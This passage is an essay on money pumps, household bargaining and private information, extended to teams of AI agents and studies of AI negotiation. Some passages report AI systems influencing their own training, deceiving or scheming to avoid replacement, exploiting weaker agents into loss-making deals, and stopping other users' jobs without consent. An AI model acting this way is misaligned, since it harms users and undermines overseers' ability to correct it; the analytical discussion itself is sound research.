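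Bellue and colleagues found that partners who earned a larger share of the income also consumed a larger share, but only in the imperfectly informed couples. The pattern remained after they controlled for signs of commitment, such as marriage and children. This supports their explanation, but a preference for separate finances could also lead couples to tell each other less and share less. The missing insurance is a second-best inefficiency, like the buyer and seller's failed trades. An insurer who also couldn't see the income could therefore hardly do better, except by bearing some of the couple's risk.

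An outsider could also profit by helping spouses hide money from each other. *Show You the Money?* (Hoel, Jain and Singh, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with low-income couples in Kenya, in which 36 percent of wives and 26 percent of husbands would give up income to keep their earnings hidden. Suppose a husband and wife split equally all the money they both know about, and each receives an extra $20 that the other doesn't know about. A bank offers each of them a secret account for $5. Someone who hides the $20 keeps $15 of it, and someone who shares it keeps only $10, so both open accounts. Each ends up with $15 instead of the $20 they would have had if both had shared, so both are worse off by their own standards, and the bank has collected $10.

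This is a money pump, and it depends on both private information and weak commitment. The spouses would like to promise each other to share, but neither could check that the other had kept the promise. Outsiders might also profit from spouses who want to reveal their income, since Hoel and colleagues found that 20 percent of wives and 31 percent of husbands would pay to do so.

### Efficient choices that do not fit together

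Many economists assume that couples bargain efficiently. In the collective model of the household, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed with Martin Browning and others, a couple can bargain in any way that leads to an efficient choice. In a common version, the household chooses the affordable bundle *x* that maximizes

$$\mu\,u_W(x)+(1-\mu)\,u_H(x),$$

where *u*<sub>W</sub> and *u*<sub>H</sub> are the wife's and husband's utilities and *μ*, between 0 and 1, is the wife's bargaining weight. If *μ* never changes, the household behaves like a single utility maximizer. But *μ* may depend on prices and on who earns what. The household then has a complete ranking at any moment, unlike an agent with incomplete preferences, but the ranking can change from one day to the next.

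Udry describes a test of this model by Browning, Chiappori and two colleagues. If a couple's total spending is fixed, each partner's income can affect what they buy only by changing *μ*. So if a dollar of the wife's income changes *μ* twice as much as a dollar of the husband's, it should change spending on every good by twice as much. Using Canadian data, the four researchers rejected the hypothesis that households act like one person, but could not reject efficiency. Duncan Thomas and Chien-Liang Chen reached the same conclusion with data from Taiwan.

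To see how efficient choices can clash, suppose a wife drinks only tea and her husband drinks only coffee. She works for a tea grower and he works for a coffee grower, and each has the final say when their employer's product is expensive. They spend $10 a day:

| | Tea costs | Coffee costs | They buy | They pay | The other day's purchase would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 packets of tea | $10 | $5 |
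| Day 2 | $1 | $2 | 5 packets of coffee | $10 | $5 |

Each purchase is efficient on its day. On day 1, the couple could buy coffee for the husband only by buying less tea for the wife, and on day 2 the reverse is true. But the two purchases together are inefficient. If the couple don't mind waiting, they could buy 10 packets of coffee on day 1 and 10 packets of tea on day 2, and each would have twice as much. The wife would have to give up her tea on day 1 and trust her husband to buy it on day 2, when he has the final say. If they can't make binding promises, she has good reason to refuse.

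If these prices keep alternating, a trader can buy 5 packets of coffee when coffee costs $1 and 5 packets of tea when tea costs $1, then sell each to the couple when its price is $2. He pays $10 and receives $20, so his profit is half of what the couple spends.

The couple pay the trader no more than they would have paid a shop, so he earns an intermediary's profit, although economists call this a money pump.

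A trader could do real harm if whichever spouse has the final say can also trade away goods the couple already own. Suppose they have 5 packets of coffee, and the wife swaps them for 4 packets of tea on a day when she has the final say. Before she drinks any, tea becomes cheap and her husband, who now has the final say, swaps the 4 packets of tea for 3 of coffee. The couple have lost 2 packets of coffee and gained nothing. Giving each spouse a veto would prevent this, as it did for Alice and Bob.

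### Pumping supermarket shoppers

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) calculated how much a trader could make from real shoppers in this way. They looked for cycles in which a household bought each basket when it could have afforded the next one, and bought the last when the first would have cost less. A single consumer with fixed preferences who spends the whole budget as well as possible would never buy in such a cycle.

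For baskets *x*¹ to *x*ⁿ, bought at prices *p*¹ to *p*ⁿ, the money pump index is

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}p^k\cdot(x^k-x^{k+1})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}p^k\cdot x^k},\qquad x^{n+1}=x^1,$$

where *p* · *x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. The top of the fraction is what the trader could make and the bottom is what the household spent. For the tea and coffee drinkers, it is (5 + 5)/20, or 50 percent.

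Echenique and colleagues used two years of checkout records for food bought by 494 households at four stores in a large Midwestern US city. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods. About 80 percent of households had at least one inconsistent cycle, but the money pump index averaged only about 6 percent, or $12.80 a month at the average food bill.

Even the 6 percent figure overstates what a trader could collect, because it applies only to periods that form a cycle. A typical household had two or three inconsistent pairs of periods out of 325. At about $26 a pair, a trader who exploited them all would make roughly $50 to $80 over two years, or between 1 and 1.5 percent of the household's food spending. The trader would also have to predict each basket months ahead and store food such as eggs and ice cream. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and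 take no position on whether real ones exist.

Some of the inconsistencies may come from errors in the recorded prices. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, although some shoppers had coupons. When they allowed for price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, no household's violations were large enough to reject consistency. Their test tends to miss real inconsistencies, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5 percent of cases.

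They also show that a buyer who switches between two utility functions can have a positive index even if prices barely change, and that the index tends to grow with the difference between the two demands. They therefore take the low index as evidence of stable preferences. For couples, a low index suggests either that bargaining power shifts little from month to month or that both partners want similar groceries. Smaller households had a higher index than larger ones, but we would expect the opposite if disagreements between members were the main cause.

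Even 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, too many to include in the index, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four periods. In a comment with the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove that calculating the mean or median index is computationally hard, which makes both impractical for large sets of checkout data.

A trader's possible profit does not by itself show that a buyer is inconsistent. Suppose someone buys 2 kilos of rice at $1 a kilo and, after a pay rise, 4 kilos at $2. The top of the fraction is 1 × (2 − 4) + 2 × (4 − 2) = $2, yet this person may like rice and now have more to spend. Echenique and colleagues avoid treating such a buyer as inconsistent by calculating the index only for inconsistent cycles. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, each corresponding to a different notion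 of utility maximization.

### Competition among would-be exploiters

Small profits are one reason we rarely see anyone running these pumps, and competition is another. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example in which the subagents are the same person on three different days. On day 1, she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight and doesn't foresee that on day 2 she will give day 3 only half as much weight as day 2. Her utility from consuming *c* on any day is ln *c*.

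She starts with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. A trader without rivals offers her the trades in the middle column:

| | Her consumption with one trader | Her consumption with competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Each trade is just good enough for her to accept, yet she ends up with less on all three days. The trader has collected about a third of a unit. If other traders could make offers, they would undercut him and each other until a unit on one day traded for a unit on another. She would still change her mind on day 2, but she would end up where she began. She would also be safe from a single trader if she could foresee her own change of mind.

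Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that this protection is general. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. Competition could help the tea and coffee drinkers in a similar way. If several traders stored both goods, their buying would raise the low prices and their selling would lower the high ones. If tea and coffee both cost $1.50 every day, the couple could buy about 6.7 packets a day instead of 5, and they would save nothing by swapping the days. However, the theorem concerns preferences that change over time, so it does not strictly cover a household whose bargaining power depends on prices.

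The result also requires preferences to be time-separable, meaning roughly that what someone consumes on one day does not affect how they compare consumption on other days. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find other conditions that protect a consumer, but point out that changing preferences can also prevent a competitive equilibrium from existing. Trading costs weaken the protection too. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only against people who misjudge their own future behaviour. A couple who don't foresee a shift in bargaining power may make this mistake.

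Competition may not protect people from costs they overlook. Laibson describes banks that advertise cheap accounts and charge hidden fees. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half its customers pay $40 in fees they did not expect, and the rest avoid the fees with effort worth $10 to them. Competition lowers the advertised price to $80, at which the bank breaks even. The unwary customers pay $120 and subsidize the careful ones, whose total is $90 including their effort. A rival that charged $100 with no hidden fees and explained the trick would attract nobody, because customers who understood it would rather stay and avoid the fees.

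Competition can also leave every subagent worse off, even though no trader profits. Suppose the person in Laibson's example starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead. In a competitive market, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off without trading. If she foresaw this on day 1, she could avoid it by signing a contract that fixed her later consumption. But on day 2 she would want to escape the contract, and Laibson notes that it would fail if a third party could help her do so.

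## Teams of AI agents

Competition protected the consumer in Laibson's example, but she kept changing her mind. In the coherence argument, competition is supposed to change the agents themselves. This matters for AI because many AI systems are composites. Some are teams of separate agents, each with its own instructions and record of what it has seen. A single model may also be a composite if training has left it with conflicting tendencies, such as to please users and to tell them the truth. If the coherence argument is right, both kinds of system will behave more like a single utility maximizer as they become more capable.

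### What competition and training remove

Selection is the usual reason to expect that systems won't remain exploitable. A system that outsiders can exploit loses resources to them, so its rivals overtake it or its developers replace it. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is based on a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky and a later conversation between Soares and Wentworth. In it, Wentworth sees no equally strong reason for systems to stop passing up gains.

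The committee that an outsider bought with separate offers loses $30 a day and will not last long. A firm at its second-best loses nothing to outsiders who know only the odds, but it earns $33.33 a round, while a rival whose single manager knows both values earns $35.

Pressure from such a rival is weaker, but it accumulates. If the two start at the same size and the rival grows by 10 percent a round while the firm grows by 9.5 percent, the rival will be about one and a half times as large as the firm after 100 rounds. The firm will also have grown enormously by then, and it need not disappear unless the two compete for the same customers.

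The rival also has to be right about the values. Suppose its manager mistakes each value for the other possible one with probability *e*, and moves the machine unless it seems to be worth $80 to the workshop and $20 to the laboratory. His average gain is then 35 − 40*e* dollars. He does no better than the two quarrelling managers if he misreads one value in 24, and worse if he misreads more. Selection therefore favours unification only if one agent can easily learn what the parts know.

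Training can select more strictly than a market, because it favours any version of a system that scores higher, even if no outsider has taken anything from the other versions. If developers score a team on its total result and the agents have no other aims, the agents have no reason to lie to each other. But if developers score each agent on its own result, training may only make each agent better at bargaining for itself.

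### What Soares's expectation needs

Soares expects very capable AI systems not to pass up free resources. His test is to ask whether the participants could find a way to end up richer if they were as smart as he is and determined to gain. The test is persuasive for Alice and Bob's side payments, but in the firm, the workshop's manager claims $80 because he is smart and determined to gain. Capable subagents would need more than intelligence to recover the firm's missing $1.67.

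If both managers could read the same accounts, that alone would let them know when a sale was worthwhile and split the gain. AI agents can exchange files and memories more easily than people can, but an agent that expects to bargain has a reason to withhold some of them.

Verifiable reports would also work. Suppose each manager can prove what the machine is worth by opening their records. A workshop manager whose machine is worth $80 will do so to justify a high price, so the laboratory can infer that a manager who proves nothing has a machine worth $0. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that no such proof is available. AI agents might be able to supply it by letting others inspect their code or logs, provided they cannot fake either.

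The subagents could also agree on a procedure before they know their types. This is easy for a team with one owner, because the developer can set the rules before handing out any tasks and the agents cannot leave. The participation constraint then disappears, so the team can use the firm's efficient procedure, even though it leaves strong managers $2.50 worse off on average. This is a good argument for Soares's view of such teams. The argument is much weaker for agents that represent different people, because those people usually know what they want before they join and can leave if the terms are bad.

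Soares accepts that merging agents need to know more than each other's utility functions, such as what each considers fair. For dividing a sum of money, he suggests giving each side a utility halfway between those of its worst and best deals. In a sale, this produces the halfway price that the firm started with, so both sides have the same reason to misstate their private values.

### Ngo's coalitions

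Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks we can learn something from private values about what capable agents will be like. In 2025 he proposed a theory of coalitional agency, in which agents consist of subagents that cooperate and compete and may have subagents of their own.

He criticizes a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under certain assumptions, a group of utility maximizers that merges into one must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. The merged agent will give all the cake to whichever of them has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cake is divided, so the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them.

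A critic replied that if Alice values cake this way, she would accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. She and Bob could therefore agree in advance to give all the cake to whichever of them takes fewer resources to supply. Ngo agreed, but thinks such deals are fragile, because whoever ends up with nothing has a strong incentive to back out.

Ngo also objects that merging in this way is not incentive-compatible. Subagents generally have to ask each other what they want, and any of them can lie. He expects them to prefer procedures that each of them does best by following, such as dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. They cannot foresee every decision they will face, so they would bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. He suggests prediction markets for combining their beliefs, auctions for choosing plans and votes for settling values.

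An incentive-compatible procedure can still let an outsider profit. Suppose a cake has 100 grams of chocolate and 100 grams of vanilla. The cutter likes both equally but does not know that the chooser eats only chocolate, so she cuts two identical pieces. A stranger then gives the cutter 50 grams of vanilla for 40 of chocolate, and gives the chooser 30 grams of chocolate for 50 of vanilla. The cutter and chooser are both better off, and the stranger keeps 10 grams of chocolate. To be safe from uninformed outsiders, a coalition needs a procedure that is efficient as well as incentive-compatible.

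Ngo accepts that keeping power divided causes some inefficiency. If a married couple divide their responsibilities, some of their decisions will clash. They could avoid this by putting one spouse in charge in exchange for a promise to consider the other's interests, but that spouse would have little reason to keep the promise. He thinks countries put up with the inefficiency of democracy for a similar reason.

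Another critic argued that merging agents would never settle for a deal when another would be better for both, and that the best deals are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. This is true of the first-best, the best they could do if they already knew each other's utilities. If they have to learn them by asking, the best they can reach may be a second-best that doesn't maximize the same weighted sum of their true utilities in every case.

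The critics also proposed ways to avoid having to ask. In one, which goes back to Tim Freeman, two AIs jointly build a successor, check its code as they build it and then hand their resources over to it. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains a readable utility function, which a neural network lacks. Even then, an AI could first rewrite itself to be furious unless it got more cake. It could then prove a demand that began as a bluff. Critics answered that each AI might infer the other's original goals from its training history, or that AIs might learn to show each other their internals in a way both could check. That would give them the verifiable reports that Soares's case needs. Ngo doubts that AIs could reliably see through others as intelligent as themselves.

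The disagreement with the selection argument is clearest in an earlier essay by Ngo. *Coalitional agency* assumes that outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining power but do not dominate the agent's behaviour. If competition or training is strong enough to dominate, his theory does not apply. Ngo considers the objection that training may change an AI's goals without its consent, and replies that AIs may eventually influence their own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge.

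He also asks what would make agreements among subagents binding, and tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. Other readers have suggested that a coalition would collapse into rule by one subagent. Ngo answers that countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. A critic replied that this may last only as long as economies need human labour. Neither side has much evidence beyond such analogies.

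### Coalitions that benefit every member

Part of the theory now has a mathematical form. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. Subagent *i*'s utility from an outcome *o* is log *P*ᵢ(*o*). The composite agent combines the distributions by multiplying them, with weights *β*ᵢ that add up to 1:

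$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A subagent benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under *P* than under its own distribution.

With only two outcomes, two subagents with different distributions cannot both benefit from combining them. Each gains only if its favoured outcome becomes more likely than under its own distribution, but the combined probability always lies between the two subagents' probabilities. If both favour the same outcome, the one that gives it the higher probability loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

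With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit. Suppose two subagents both strongly favour outcome C but have different second choices:

| | A | B | C | Average utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 19% | 1% | 80% | −0.54 |
| Second subagent alone | 1% | 19% | 80% | −0.54 |
| Multiplied, equal weights | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.51 |
| Averaged, equal weights | 10% | 10% | 80% | −0.81 |

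Multiplying favours what the subagents have in common, so C becomes more likely and both gain. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen subagent decide. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off.

Some sets of subagents provably cannot all benefit, whatever the weights. If a subagent has parts of its own, it can gain from joining a coalition while one of those parts loses.

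The model takes each subagent's distribution as given, so it contains no private information. If subagents had to report their own distributions, some would gain by exaggerating. Suppose one subagent puts 60 percent on A and 40 percent on B, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights and honest reports, A has a 50 percent chance. If the first subagent instead claims 90 percent for A, that chance rises to 71 percent, which the first subagent prefers. The theorems show that a coalition can be good for all its members, but they don't show that the members would honestly report the distributions needed to form it.

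### Agents that bargain with secrets

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that AI teams already have the features that worry economists when one party delegates work to another. The party that delegates is called the principal, and may be a person or a supervising AI. The agents doing the work see things that the principal does not, because each model can take in only a limited amount of text, its internal calculations are hard to read, and it may not reveal its reasoning. If the agents' goals also differ from the principal's, the result is agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the team does.

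Rauba and colleagues argue that better technology will not let the supervisor see everything, because reading a model's internal state does not reliably reveal what it intends, and a supervisor who checked every step would have little reason to delegate. The second reason seems stronger, since it holds even if the first problem is solved. Their evidence for conflicting goals comes mainly from tests in which models deceived people or schemed to avoid replacement, but agents working for different users have conflicting goals without any scheming.

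*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five AI models released by 2025. Each buyer had a private maximum price, each seller had a private minimum, and the pair had ten rounds to agree. When a mutually beneficial deal existed, they reached one about 94 percent of the time overall, with rates ranging from 86 to 98 percent depending on the model and its role.

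This is more than one would expect from skilled, self-interested traders. For an item taken from Craigslist with a lowest past price of $100, the seller's minimum was drawn uniformly from $60 to $90 and the buyer's maximum from $40 to $210. Myerson and Satterthwaite's method gives a second-best rule of trading only if the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum by about $14 or more, which completes about 89 percent of beneficial deals. The comparison is rough, because the models did not know these exact odds. But it suggests that some of them could have done better for themselves by pretending to have tighter limits, and that the pairs wasted less because they didn't.

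The tournament does not support the inference that better bargainers might waste more, since OpenAI's o3 kept the largest share of the gains in both roles and had the highest deal rates. It did so partly at the expense of weaker models. In 200 of the 600 scenarios given to each pair, no price could suit both sides. When o3 was the buyer in these scenarios, sellers accepted a loss-making deal 5 percent of the time on average. GPT-4.1 did so 11.5 percent of the time, while o3 never did when it played itself. With any other buyer, sellers accepted such deals no more than 0.4 percent of the time on average.

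Each seller knew its own minimum and could have refused to sell for less, so private information does not explain these losses. The proof that uninformed outsiders cannot profit relies on the participation constraint, under which agents refuse such deals. It therefore does not apply to an agent that can be persuaded to violate its own limits.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested the effect of one side learning the other's secret. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice, and the price was set halfway between their offers. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so every buyer and seller could have accepted a fixed price between the two ranges of limits. All five models reached a deal at least 97.5 percent of the time.

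Surprisingly, sellers run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 47 percent of the gain when neither side knew the other's limit, but only 29 percent when the seller alone knew both limits. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's limit about two-thirds of the time, while informed agents gave way instead of using what they knew. In the firm, a tip about the laboratory's value was worth up to $16.67 to the workshop, but these sellers would have lost money by buying such information.

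Training can make agents bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. With one training method, the trained seller pushed its average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. When they trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself, rewarding each role only for its own profit, it closed fewer deals, and the pair's total gain fell by up to 14 percent of what was available. A price that suited both sides always existed, so private information did not make this loss unavoidable.

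### Losses that do not come from secrets

AI teams can waste resources even if every agent has the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job and chose between two servers. In one test, nine agents had one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, and every agent had just seen proof that A was working again after a failure. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which the agents also knew that the repair would last, all nine chose A, so the team completed six jobs instead of eight.

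Any one of the nine agents could have guaranteed its own success by choosing B instead of taking a six-in-nine chance at A. The agents didn't know how many others remained, but they knew 16 had started and could have expected a crowd. If nine agents who knew their number had each chosen at random, using the probabilities that served them best (about 81 percent for A), they would have completed about 7.3 jobs on average. So roughly 0.7 of the two missing jobs comes from the agents having no way to divide up the servers, and the other 1.3 from poor choices.

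Ezaki and colleagues found a remedy for two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When they gave each agent in a group a different number, without saying what it was for, the agents spread out and completed more jobs.

Sometimes the users' choices cause the loss before their agents meet. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two people each choose an AI model to negotiate for them, and one can also buy a tool that improves her bargaining position. Each does best individually by choosing a cheap model, and she also buys the tool, so each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both had chosen an expensive model and she had not bought the tool, their payoffs would have been 3.91 and 4.23. Like the two prisoners, they have no secrets from each other but cannot make a binding agreement. An outsider who could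 enforce the better arrangement could charge them up to 0.34 in total.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and in all four the teams did worse overall, even when the agents could message each other. In one setting, up to 16 researchers shared a limited overnight budget for running AI jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for a coordinator using the same model.

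A simulated clinic helps to separate missing information from other causes. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. In some scenarios a patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in others the facts were scattered across several calls. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment:

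| Model | Facts together: team | Facts together: coordinator | Facts scattered: team | Facts scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |

For GPT-5.6-sol, scattering the facts widened the gap between team and coordinator from 4 points to almost 36. For Opus 5, the gap was about the same whether or not the facts were scattered. In 80 percent of the scattered cases that the Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end but the patient still had no appointment. The teams' overall success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when they received firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on what other callers said and finish each booking before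 ending the call. The Opus 5 coordinator reached 84.3 percent without those instructions.

Even the scattered facts were not the kind of private information that causes the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem, because no agent gained by hiding them. A better way of passing them on could therefore recover the loss without paying agents to be honest. The same is true when personal assistants placed group orders. One user's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the request survived 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without the rule.

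These teams are far from their second-best, so an outsider could profit from them without learning anyone's private information. In the shared-budget setting, adding an agent to direct the others and telling it to rank jobs by value lifted the Claude teams of four and eight above the coordinator. Someone could sell that service and keep part of the gain. But ranking jobs by value leaves some users' work undone, and those users might reasonably refuse unless the others compensated them. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and the runs in which this happened usually produced more value in total.
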